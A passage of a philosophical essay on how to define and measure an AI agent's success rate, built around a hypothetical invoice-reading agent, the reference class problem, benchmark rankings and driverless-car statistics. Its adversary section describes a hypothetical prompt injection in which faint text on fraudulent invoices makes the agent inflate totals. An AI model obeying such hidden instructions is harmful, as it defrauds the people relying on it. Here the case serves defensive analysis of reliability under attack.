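But the clause depends on what we count as background. If Camille's magic is part of the background, then Ben's intention to throw does guarantee a hit, and he passes. Santorio has to leave the magic out to get the right result. The success view can get the same result by including throws that Camille doesn't steer. Similarly, if a separate program corrects every figure the agent enters, an evaluator can switch that program off to find out what the agent contributes.

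The two approaches are harder to compare when a system only gets cases it has seen before. Imagine a landlord who receives the same 40 bills every month, each for an amount fixed by contract. His agent has memorised the 40 amounts. It reads only the supplier's name on each bill and is always right.

The agent's success rate is 100% on the landlord's actual bills, so he can rely on it if only those count, but it fails on every bill with a changed amount. The competence clause doesn't settle which bills should count. If the bills are held fixed, the agent's stored list is causally sufficient for a correct entry, so the agent satisfies the clause. It fails the clause only if we let the amounts vary, which means considering the same extra bills.

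The agent's reliance on memory counts against the claim that it can read totals, but not against the claim that it can make correct entries, which is what the landlord wanted. Harding and Sharadin take a similar view of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. They think that if he had memorised every such vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Memory would then be his method, since there would be no vase on which it failed.

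The extra clause therefore seems unnecessary for claims about reliability, as long as whoever makes the claim states which situations it covers. The conditional analysis comes closer to having such a clause, because its behavioural test can discard remembered answers as failed cases of aiming, which may change the success rate. Suppose an agent remembers the totals on 50 of 100 invoices and reads the other 50, getting 30 of those right. Its success rate is 60% if we discard the remembered answers and 80% if we keep them. A company whose invoices are all new should expect 60%, while one that keeps receiving the same mix of remembered and new invoices should expect 80%.

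How a system succeeds still matters as evidence, because nobody can test every kind of situation. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the word-matching shortcut before they could write sentences that would make it fail. An evaluator who learned that the landlord's agent never looks at the amounts would know to test it with a changed bill, even if 12 months of perfect entries had given her no reason to do so.

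## The reference class problem: one system, many success rates

The landlord's agent, which has memorised 40 bills, has a success rate of 100% on those bills and 0% on bills with a changed amount. Philosophers call the set of cases used to calculate a rate the reference class. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different rates, and we can't tell from the case itself which class to use.

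### An Englishman in Madeira

John Venn, the logician behind the Venn diagram, described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Venn took a probability to be a proportion within a long series of similar cases. But every individual has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so both figures apply to him when his doctor decides whether to send him there.

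Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in general terms in *The Theory of Probability*, published in English in 1949. To find the probability of a single event, we have to place it in a class, and it will fit into many classes with different probabilities. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For John Smith that would be Englishmen with consumption, but the doctor has no figures for that class and can't work them out from the figures he has. If its members make up less than a tenth of each of the two larger groups, Madeira could help all of them or none. Reichenbach thought that in such a case we can't draw a conclusion until we know more about the people who belong to both groups.

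Many philosophers treated this as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argued that the other main views of probability have the same problem. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. The chance of two heads in two tosses is 1/4 if the cases are the four possible sequences, but 1/3 if they are no heads, one head and two heads. On the logical view, a probability is how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on whether the doctor's evidence is that John Smith is English or that he has consumption. On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Sending John Smith to Madeira is an instance of both sending an Englishman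 there and sending someone with consumption there, and these set-ups have different tendencies.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with one another, but then their theory gives the doctor no reason to prefer one belief about Madeira to another. If they add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek concludes that the problem affects every theory informative enough to constrain how we reason and decide.

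Hájek thinks John Smith has no unconditional probability of benefiting, because a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. The probability of benefiting is at most 10% given that someone is English and 90% given that someone has consumption, and those two statements don't conflict. He admits that the doctor still has to decide which figure to act on.

His argument also affects the success view, because the probabilities that Jaster would fall back on need a reference class too.

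### The generality problem

A parallel dispute in the theory of knowledge concerns process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman defended in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that formed her belief can be described as sight, which is fairly reliable, or as recognising a typical maple leaf, which is more reliable. Because the window is a solid obstruction, the process can also be described as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

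Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable.
2. The particular process that produced Smith's belief happened once. Reliability is a tendency, so it belongs to types of process, which can happen again.
3. Every particular process belongs to indefinitely many types, and these differ in reliability.
4. Reliabilism therefore implies nothing about Smith's belief until its defenders say which type counts.
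5. They need a general rule for choosing the type. The rule has to give believable verdicts without relying on a prior judgement about whether the belief is justified.
6. No rule drawn from common sense, science or the context of a conversation does this.

They conclude that reliabilism looks hopeless. They argue that without a rule, it is like the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, when the theory's defender decides which types are suitable by looking at the winners.

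Mark Heller argues that we don't need a general rule, because people routinely use the word "reliable" without difficulty and can tell from context which type is meant. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes happens. If Jones lists three ways to start his old car (rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key) and then calls the one he has just used reliable, we know which three types he has in mind. But if Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may not be thinking about types of process at all, and what he says is still true. He could also have the wrong type in mind, for example if he assumes that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light when she had recognised its song.

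Another reply accepts the problem but denies that it counts against reliabilism in particular. *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop, 2009) gives the example of a doctor, Sandra, who has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree with three questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, because she knows it makes these judgements more reliably than doctors do. Her belief about the patient is surely justified, because she used a reliable method. But her belief also belongs to indefinitely many other types, so anyone who gives that reason, reliabilist or not, has to explain why the decision tree's reliability is the one that matters.

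Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied that Bishop's examples don't create the same problem for every theory. Juan Comesaña defended reliabilism differently. He suggested that philosophers need to explain anyway what it is to base a belief on particular evidence, and that once they have this explanation, it will also pick out the right type of process. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this leaves the problem unsolved and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. An overview on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, reports no agreement on whether any proposed solution works.

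### When the invoices change

The agent in the ledger example correctly entered 89.1% of the totals it attempted when 70% of the invoices were printed, 20% scanned and 10% handwritten. Suppose a builder uses the same agent on 1,000 invoices, of which 20% are printed, 30% scanned and 50% handwritten. The agent's accuracy on each kind is unchanged, and it still hands over 40% of the handwritten ones.

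A rival agent attempts every invoice and gets 85% of the printed ones right, 80% of the scanned ones and 70% of the handwritten ones.

| | Company's mix (70/20/10) | Builder's mix (20/30/50) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original agent, printed | 665 of 700 | 190 of 200 |
| Original agent, scanned | 160 of 200 | 240 of 300 |
| Original agent, handwritten | 30 of 60 | 150 of 300 |
| **Original agent, all attempts** | **855/960 = 89.1%** | **580/800 = 72.5%** |
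| Rival, printed | 595 of 700 | 170 of 200 |
| Rival, scanned | 160 of 200 | 240 of 300 |
| Rival, handwritten | 70 of 100 | 350 of 500 |
| **Rival, all attempts** | **825/1,000 = 82.5%** | **760/1,000 = 76%** |

The original agent is better for the company and the rival is better for the builder. The original agent is 10 points better on print and 20 points worse on handwriting, so the ranking depends on how many invoices of each kind there are. If the mix shifts steadily from the company's to the builder's, the two agents have equal success rates when about 39% of the invoices are handwritten.

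If two agents both attempt everything, one that is better on every kind of invoice will have the higher overall rate under any mix, but it may not if one of them hands over difficult cases. For example, a third agent might attempt all of the company's invoices and get 96% of the printed, 81% of the scanned and 55% of the handwritten ones right. It beats the original agent on every kind, but its overall rate is (672 + 162 + 55)/1,000 = 88.9%, slightly below 89.1%, because it attempted 40 more handwritten invoices. A success rate depends on the mix of invoices attempted, which may differ from the mix that arrived.

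### Rankings that changed in real tests

A similar reversal appears in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which took questions from many existing benchmarks and sorted them by subject and by the skill they require. Fifteen open-weight models answered questions from a pool of 32,954 in English. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models (29.5%), the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. Which model came out best would depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

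Some of these reversals may be chance, since models with similar scores can easily swap places. The classifier that labelled the questions by subject also matched the reference labels only about 87% of the time. But the mix of subjects does vary a lot, even between tests that people use to summarise a model's general ability. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena and more than half of MMLU. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a difference between a model's Korean and English scores may reflect the subjects as well as the language.

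Scores can also change with the source of the tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* from 731 programming tasks from 11 public projects and 276 from private code they had bought from start-ups. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%, so it did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on public code but much better on private code.

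Sonnet 4 led by only six or seven of the public tasks, which could easily be luck. GPT-5's lead of about 18 out of 276 is less likely to be. However, the published results for the two sets cover mostly different models, so they may come from different rounds of testing. If the limits on steps or spending differed between rounds, part of the fall in scores would be due to background conditions. The models may also have seen some of the public projects in training, although Deng and colleagues chose projects with licences meant to make that less likely. The commercial scores are still more relevant to a company with its own private code.

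Even dropping a few tasks can change a ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) searched for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work. With all the tasks included, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode and 74.7% in one called Terminus-KIRA. Without the flagged tasks, it scored 88.2% and 88.4%, so ForgeCode's seven-point lead had come entirely from those tasks. ForgeCode fell from second place to fifth, and Terminus-KIRA rose from eleventh to fourth.

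### Classes that are too broad or too narrow

A class is too broad if it hides a difference we already know about. The company's 89.1% is accurate, but anyone who uses it to predict the agent's success on a handwritten invoice ignores the 50% rate for those invoices in the same records. Conee and Feldman make this point about the type "brief and hasty scanning". A glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has, so a single rate for glances is a poor guide to either belief.

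Overall scores can also hide differences between systems. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy was within five percentage points. The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the median was 4.70 points when each pair's gap was measured in each subject and then averaged. A buyer who treated two such models as interchangeable could be wrong about most of the subjects she cared about.

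Someone can also broaden a class on purpose. In another of Bishop's examples, Paula spends an afternoon doing a few thousand easy sums to balance her chequebook, then five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by pointing out that nearly everything she came to believe between noon and five o'clock was true. The seller of the invoice agent could likewise add 9,000 printed invoices to the company's 1,000. The agent's rate would rise to (855 + 8,550)/(960 + 9,000) = 94.4%, even though it would read handwriting no better than before.

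To be certain that a class wasn't too broad, we would have to know that its success rate stayed the same however we divided it. The handwritten invoices, for example, might be divided into neat and messy ones, or into those in blue ink and those in pencil. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can establish with finite data that the rate stays the same, because it would have to do so for every possible division.

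Making the class as narrow as possible does not solve the problem, because a guess can then count as perfectly reliable. Conee and Feldman consider a rule that puts two processes in the same type only if they share every feature that helped to cause the belief. Each type then leads to just one belief, and if that belief is a mathematical truth, the process is perfectly reliable even if the person was guessing. In another of their examples, Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, so under this rule his process is as reliable as an expert's.

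If we take a single invoice and fix everything that could affect the result, including the model's random token choices, any agent will get the total either right or wrong, so its success rate will be 100% or 0%. An agent that just enters the last number on the page then ties with a competent one on any invoice where the total comes last. If we let the random choices vary, an agent might have a rate of 70% on the same invoice, which is more informative. But that rate applies only to that invoice, and the company has no use for the rate once somebody has entered the total correctly.

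### Whether the problem refutes the proportional account

The proportional account counts successes among the relevant situations, and a critic could say that "relevant" is as uninformative as "suitable" was in the theory about horses. A developer who wants a high rate can count printed invoices and a competitor can count handwritten ones, and the account doesn't imply that either is wrong. Defining the relevant invoices as those a capable agent should be able to read would assume the idea of capability the account is supposed to explain. Conee and Feldman reject a version of reliabilism for a similar reason. That version recognises only two types of process, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, so the evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified.

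The critic could add that some capability claims are plainly true or false even when nobody has specified a reference class. A pocket calculator can add, and UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random, can't keep accounts. If we know this without choosing a reference class, perhaps ability isn't a proportion.

The alternative is to treat a capability claim as incomplete until someone names the reference class, just as saying a town is 50 miles away is incomplete without saying from where. This applies Hájek's answer to the question about John Smith to success rates. On this view, the agent has a success rate of 89.1% on the company's invoices and 72.5% on the builder's, but no single rate on invoices in general. Jaster's account already allows for this, since she lets the speaker decide which facts to hold fixed.

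The account can also explain the clear cases. A calculator's success rate is close to 100% in almost any class that a speaker would have in mind, and UNIFORM's is close to zero, so nobody needs to ask which class the speaker meant. The critic can still fairly object that calculators with flat batteries form a class too, and that we need a reason to leave them out. Answering that objection requires rules about relevance, but the account could be correct before anyone has finished writing them.

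Switching to another account wouldn't avoid the problem. The conditional analysis requires reliable success across a task's queries, so someone has to say which invoices belong to the task. The possibilist has to say which facts to hold fixed. This reply is much like Bishop's on behalf of reliabilism, and it has the same weakness, since showing that every account has the problem doesn't solve it.

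A better reason to think that the claims are incomplete, rather than that the account is false, is that nobody needs a single verdict on the invoice agent. The company can truthfully say that the agent outperforms the rival even though the builder can truthfully deny it. Conee and Feldman wanted one verdict on whether Smith's belief is justified, so a theory that gave different verdicts for different types would have failed. Heller's appeal to context is also more convincing here than it was for Smith and her maple, because a buyer usually knows roughly what invoices she receives and can write that mix into the contract.

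If we accept this, a customer would learn very little from a general claim such as "Our agent can read invoices," and there might be no fact about which of two agents is better at invoices in general. Many benchmark rankings would hold only for the mix of questions their makers happened to collect.

It also leaves open Hájek's question about what to act on. Suppose a supplier sends a handwritten invoice for £40,000. The agent's success rate is 89.1% on all its attempts, 50% on handwriting and 75% (nine of 12 attempts) on this supplier's handwriting. All three figures are correct, and the manager still has to decide whether to pay someone to check the entry.

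She is better placed than John Smith's doctor if many such invoices arrive. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistics to reduce the problem, although statistics can't settle a single case. If one clerk uses the 50% rate for this supplier and another uses the 75% rate, the supplier's next 100 handwritten invoices will probably show which rate is more accurate. The result for the £40,000 invoice alone can't show this, because a correct or a wrong entry could happen under either rate.

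## Principles for choosing the relevant situations

The manager who received the handwritten invoice for £40,000 had three correct success rates and no rule for choosing between them. Philosophers and engineers have suggested several rules, some for interpreting someone else's claim and others for deciding what to do with the agent. Because the rules serve different purposes, two of them can give different success rates without either being wrong.

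### What the speaker holds fixed

On the success view, the relevant situations are those that share certain facts with the actual situation, and the speaker's context determines which facts. Jaster uses this to explain how Fred, who has a broken arm, both can and can't do a handstand. If we hold only his muscles and sense of balance fixed, he succeeds in most of the relevant situations, because his arm is usually healthy in them. If we also hold the broken arm fixed, he nearly always fails. Philosophers say that Fred has the general ability to do a handstand, which depends on his success rate over a wide class of situations, but lacks the specific ability, which depends on his success rate over a narrow one.

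Jaster thinks that for general abilities we hold fixed the agent's stable features, most of which happen to be internal. She rejects some philosophers' view that a general ability depends only on the agent's internal features, because the ability to baptise someone depends on social practices, and the ability to recognise a building depends on what the building looks like. We also ignore some internal facts, such as a broken leg when we ask whether someone has the general ability to jump. The invoice agent's parameters are stable in this sense, and so is a prompt that the company has built into its software.

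An agent can have a specific ability without the general one. In another of Jaster's examples, a child can't work most lighters but is holding an unusually easy one, so she can light the firecracker in her other hand. An AI agent in a sales demonstration may likewise have only the specific ability if the seller has brought invoices from the one supplier whose layout it reads well.

Circumstances can also mask a general ability, as a cramp masks a swimmer's ability to swim. On the conditional analysis, the filter that blocks all of the earlier model's hate speech likewise masks the model's general ability to produce it. The model lacks only the deployment-specific capability, which is the ability to produce hate speech under the conditions of that particular deployment. A thief who copied the parameters would get the model without the filter.

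A mask can be a safeguard, but it can also block useful work. If the company's ledger software rejects every entry above £10,000, the agent will fail on every invoice above that amount, even when it reads the invoice perfectly. The company should then change the software rather than replace the agent.

Claims about conditions that don't currently hold need particular care because they can be ambiguous. Jaster shows that "Fred can run a marathon in hot weather" has several readings. It may mean that Fred would have the ability if the weather were hot, which leaves open whether he has it now. It may also mean that he already has the ability to run marathons in the heat, even if he lives somewhere cold. A seller who says the agent can read handwriting "with some extra training" is making the first kind of claim, since the agent can't do it yet. A seller who says it can read handwriting "with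 a sharper scanner" may be making the second kind, and the company can test the current agent on sharp scans before buying the scanner.

This principle explains how people can agree about Fred's arm and still disagree about whether he "can" do a handstand. It doesn't determine which facts people should hold fixed, so a seller can still quote the agent's 95% success rate on printed invoices. The company should ask the seller which facts he had in mind, but it needs another rule to choose its own class of situations.

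### Normal conditions

Greco gives the example of a baseball player who can hit fastballs. It doesn't count against him that he would miss them in the dark or with sand in his eyes, because what matters is whether he succeeds in conditions normal for the task. Sosa makes a similar point by dividing a full competence into its seat, its shape and its situation. A driver keeps the seat of her competence, the underlying skill, while she is asleep. To be in the right shape she must be awake and sober, and to be in the right situation she must be at the wheel on a passable road.

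Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, applies the idea to a harder case, in which Artemis shoots at a target and hits it. Apollo has secretly put a force field around every other target, so she would have missed any of those. To decide whether the hit was an exercise of ability or luck, Kikkert considers only situations at least as normal as the actual one for the task in question. Artemis has exercised her ability to hit targets, because the relevant targets are ordinary ones like the one she hit, but she hasn't exercised an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, since she would miss most of those. Similarly, someone can have the ability to swim a mile in very cold water without being able to do it in high waves.

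This gives us a reason to leave out calculators with flat batteries, something we lacked when we considered the reference class problem. It also seems sensible to leave out invoices that nobody could read. Suppose that ten of the agent's 35 wrong entries for printed invoices came from files that were cut off before the total. Without those ten, its success rate rises from 95% to 665/690, or 96.4%.

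"Normal" can mean either usual or proper. If half the scans in an office are crooked, crooked scans are usual there but not proper. A company that counts only proper scans will overestimate how many entries will be right, and a seller can blame almost any failure on a scan that wasn't quite proper. If the company counts the usual scans instead, it has to find out how often each kind arrives. It is then choosing situations by frequency, which is a different principle.

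The broken files had no total to read, so they are a poor test of whether the agent can read totals. They still belong in a test of whether the company can rely on the agent, because a careful clerk would have noticed that half the page was missing and asked for another copy. I would therefore be wrong to treat the 96.4% as a forecast of correct entries.

### The narrowest class with enough data

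Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This advice is attractive for decisions about a single case. Kikkert imagines two surgeons, one with a higher overall success rate for an operation and the other with better results for a particular type of patient. A patient of that type should usually choose the second surgeon, because the overall rate includes many people unlike her.

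The philosopher Wesley Salmon added that the class should be homogeneous, meaning no further fact would divide it into parts with different success rates. He wanted the broadest class that meets this condition, because dividing a class by something irrelevant only leaves less data in each part. If the agent got 90 of 100 flatbed scans right and 70 of 100 phone photographs, the 200 scanned invoices don't form a homogeneous class, and the company should treat the two kinds separately. It has no reason to separate the printed invoices by the colour of the supplier's logo if the agent does equally well with every colour.

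The narrowest class on record for the £40,000 invoice is handwritten invoices from the same supplier, and the agent got nine of those 12 right. We can't learn much from 12 attempts, because an agent with a true rate of 50% for this supplier would still get nine or more right about 7% of the time. The manager should probably keep using the 50% rate for all handwritten invoices until she has more results.

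There may also be no single narrowest class. The invoice belongs both to the class of handwritten invoices from this supplier and to the class of handwritten invoices for large amounts. Neither class contains the other, and their success rates may differ. Jaster finds the same when she orders abilities by how specific they are. Singing on stage in front of Adele is more specific than singing on stage, but doing a handstand with a broken arm is neither more nor less specific than doing one on stage while drunk.

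The narrowest class with enough data also depends on what the company records. If a clerk starts noting the colour of ink, a new class becomes available, but the agent hasn't changed. The principle is therefore a strange definition of ability, though it remains a reasonable way to choose an estimate for the next invoice.

### Expected use

Engineers usually start from how people will use a system. In classical reliability engineering, as Rabanser and colleagues describe it, reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing, for a stated time and in stated operating conditions. Calculating it requires an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand the system will meet and how often each occurs. The success rate is then an average weighted by those frequencies, which is why the same agent had a rate of 89.1% for the company and 72.5% for the builder.

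Makers of driverless cars also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The profile describes how often each condition occurs, while the domain defines which conditions are included. A car that reaches the edge of its domain is supposed to stop safely or give control to a person. This suggests that a situation should be left out of a success rate only if the system stops or hands over to a person when that situation arises. If the company excludes handwritten invoices from its success rate but lets the agent go on entering them, the errors still reach the ledger.

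Under the conditional analysis, an evaluator testing a claim about a specific deployment similarly holds fixed whatever the operator fixes and varies only the conditions that will vary in use. On a developer's website, for example, users control the wording of their requests but not the sampling settings or the hidden instructions. In a customer-service system, users who pick questions from a menu don't control the wording either.

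One weakness of an operational profile is that it weights situations by how often they occur, even if some matter more to the company. Suppose printed invoices account for 40% of the money the company is billed, scanned ones for 20% and handwritten ones for 40%. If the agent still hands over 40% of the handwritten ones, and the amount on an invoice doesn't affect its accuracy, it correctly enters 89.1% of the invoices it attempts by number, but (38 + 16 + 12)/(40 + 20 + 24) = 78.6% by value.

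A new system can also change how people work. Once staff know that the agent accepts phone photographs, they may stop asking suppliers for printed copies. If the mix becomes 40% printed, 50% scanned and 10% handwritten, the agent's success rate falls to 810/960, or 84.4%, even though it reads each kind as accurately as before. The company's profile from last year is still the best starting point for ordinary bookkeeping, provided someone keeps checking it against the incoming post.

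### Driverless cars and the miles they drive

Comparing how often AI systems fail requires a record of how much each one was used. Companies that test driverless cars on public roads in California report disengagements, which are exits from self-driving mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. They found that ranking the companies by total disengagements gave a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile, because a company whose cars drive further has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

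Pan and colleagues also estimated how each company's rate per mile changed over time. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2% a month, which would have cut it by roughly 40% over two years. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would under the Poisson model, the usual statistical model for counts. After they allowed for this, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction, and Zoox showed no clear change. The figures are too old to describe today's cars, but they show how an apparent improvement can disappear once the analyst accounts for the extra variation.

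Some miles are harder to drive than others, so a company can lower its self-driving cars' disengagements per mile by moving its tests from crowded streets to empty ones. A nervous test driver can also raise that rate by taking over early. Disengagements therefore aren't a good measure of whether a car is safer than a human driver. To measure that, we need to compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers in similar situations.

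In the following invented example, the driverless cars are worse than people on both kinds of road but have a lower crash rate overall.

| | Crashes per million miles, city | Crashes per million miles, motorway | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles, overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human drivers | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Driverless cars | 5 | 1.2 | 90% | 1.58 |

The self-driving cars look 37% safer than human drivers because they do most of their driving on motorways. On the same mix of roads, people would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, and the cars have about 22% more than that.

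The crashes counted have to match as well. Suppose people have four minor crashes per million miles but report only two, while a driverless car company has three and reports them all. The driverless cars would appear to crash 50% more often than people when they actually crash 25% less often. An analyst could count only crashes serious enough that nearly everyone reports them, but these are rarer, so she would need many more miles of data to get a useful estimate.

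She also has to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with. Human crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, who in Sosa's terms have the skill but aren't in the right shape. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver should leave them out, but a city that wants fewer road deaths should include them if driverless cars would replace some of their journeys. Similarly, if the cars don't run in snow, it is fair to exclude the miles that people drive in snow, but the resulting figure won't help a town that needs taxis all winter.

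### A curve instead of a single class

Another approach is to report how success changes as the task gets harder, instead of looking for one class of situations. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a high jumper in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. We can't predict her next jump from the fact that she has cleared 85% of her attempts unless we also know how high the bars were. But if we know that she can clear at most two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

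An evaluator can profile an AI system using a list of 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory. A language model uses written criteria to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability a test question demands. The evaluator can then estimate the level of demand at which the system starts to fail. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems this way and found more variation between capabilities than between model families.

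Ideally, someone would rate the tasks in a real job on the same scale. Prunty and colleagues say this is rarely feasible because it would require either employees to rate a great many individual tasks or a ready-made collection of them. Instead, they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. These ratings measure importance, not difficulty, and a job may depend almost entirely on working memory but never demand more than a little of it. The resulting scores therefore don't show whether a system is good enough for a job, and Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to try out first.

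The invoice agent's success rates of 95% on print, 80% on scans and 50% on handwriting already form a crude curve. The curve describes the agent, and each buyer can supply her own weights for the three kinds of invoice. The builder could have predicted his 72.5% from the company's results before buying, as long as his invoices of each kind were as difficult as the company's.

The agent's success rate on handwritten invoices may differ between the company and the builder. Suppose the agent gets 60% of handwritten totals right when the page has only one figure that could be the total, and 20% when it has several. If a quarter of the company's handwritten invoices have several, its rate on handwriting is 50%. If half of the builder's do, his rate on handwriting is 40%, and his overall rate is 550/800, or 69%. Each point on a curve averages over the kinds of difficulty the curve leaves out, so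 the reference class problem recurs at each point. The curve is still more useful to a buyer than the single figure of 89.1%, and a seller who has the separate rates has little reason not to publish them.

### Cases an adversary would choose

All of these principles assume that nobody selects the invoices to make the agent fail, but a dishonest supplier might. Pan and colleagues warn that the material an agent reads can contain hidden instructions, and want a description of a system's operating conditions to cover attacks. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks and test only ordinary variation and accidental faults.

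Suppose a fraudster sends the company ten invoices with pale text that a clerk wouldn't notice. The text tells the agent to enter ten times the printed total, and the agent obeys on nine of them. Adding these ten invoices to the agent's other attempts lowers its success rate only from 89.1% to 856/970, or 88.2%. But the fraudster has learned that the trick works. If he sends 200 the next month and the agent obeys on 180, the rate falls to 875/1,160, or 75.4%. An operational profile can't give such invoices a stable weight, because how many arrive depends on how often the agent fails. The company should report the agent's 10% success rate on these invoices separately from the average.

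With enough time and money, an adversary could probably fool any agent or human clerk, but that doesn't mean no clerk can read an invoice. A claim about reliability under attack therefore has to specify what the attacker can do. For example, the attacker might be able to print anything on an invoice and try 200 times, but not log in to the company's computers. The relevant rate is the agent's success rate against the most effective kind of attack within those limits. By that standard, the invoice agent isn't reliable, and the company shouldn't let it approve payments unless something else, such as a comparison with the original order, would catch an inflated total.

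For a dangerous task the highest rate matters instead, as with the best of the ten prompts.

### Whether AI agents have an operational profile

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet apply to agents built on language models, because three things it needs are ill-defined:

- **Failure:** an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks a rule nobody wrote down.
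- **The operational profile:** an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed set of demands with known frequencies.
- **The operating conditions:** agents behave partly at random, and the software, data and users around them keep changing.

This argument is convincing for a general assistant that can browse the web and carry out whatever its user asks, but less so for the invoice agent. The company can define a failure as a wrong total or a change to any other record, and take its profile from last year's mail. But if the company lets the agent look up unclear invoices on suppliers' websites, the agent may encounter almost anything there. The problem comes mostly from how much an agent is free to do, so an operator can reduce it by removing tools the job doesn't need.

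In September 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed that a claim about an AI system's reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition has to cover wrong results and unacceptable methods, such as unauthorised actions. The operating conditions include the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools and any changes the developer expects. The evidence should come from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it stays valid only while the conditions remain much the same.

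The two groups disagree less than it may seem. Rabanser and colleagues also want proper definitions eventually, but they think researchers should measure what they can in the meantime. They point out that software engineers counted defects before they had a mature theory of reliability. In their own tests of 15 models, they reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Most models still performed well with the faults and the new formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

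That result suggests an evaluator should vary the wording whenever users will write their own instructions. It also shows that an evaluator who measures first still has to choose a reference class. Someone had to choose the tasks, the rewordings and the 20%, and an agent whose tools fail one time in a thousand will have a different success rate. Under Pan and colleagues' proposal, the person responsible at least has to write those choices down. The proposal can't supply the frequencies for a general assistant, and a developer who doesn't know them should give separate rates for particular uses.

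### Writing down a class

A company can use these principles together by starting with the purpose of the claim, which largely determines which facts to hold fixed, which to vary, how to weight the situations and which situations to exclude. Here are two classes of situations for the same invoice agent.

| | Everyday bookkeeping | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether a person must check each entry | To find out whether a supplier could get an inflated total into the ledger |
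| Facts held fixed | Model version, prompt, sampling settings, scanner and ledger software | The same |
| What varies | The invoices that might arrive, and the model's random choices | Anything a supplier could print on an invoice |
| Weights | Each kind's share of last year's post, with a second figure weighted by money | None, since the company wants the lowest rate for any kind of attack |
| Exclusions | Advertisements and duplicates, which a clerk removes before scanning | Attacks that require access to the company's computers |

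The company should write down which invoices it will exclude before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants the project to succeed could decide that the 30 handwritten invoices the agent got wrong were illegible, exclude them, and raise the agent's success rate to 855/930, or 91.9%. An exclusion should depend only on the invoice, and somebody must be able to apply it in daily use as well as in the test. The clerk can throw away advertisements every morning, but can't identify in advance the invoices that the agent will get wrong.

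The class of situations for bookkeeping includes the ten broken files, because similar files will probably arrive again. Every situation in it uses the company's own prompt, because staff can't change it. The company can then claim that this version of the agent, with this prompt and equipment, attempts 96% of invoices like last year's and enters the right total on 89.1% of those it attempts. If the developer replaces the model in March, that changes one of the fixed facts, so the company will have to test the new version before making the same claim.

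## How high the success rate must be

The company knows that its agent enters the right total on 89.1% of the invoices it attempts, but not whether that rate is high enough to say that the agent can do the job. The success view requires success in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations. Jaster doesn't name a figure; she writes that what counts as sufficient "will vary – and rightly so."

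### Whether "can" still means anything

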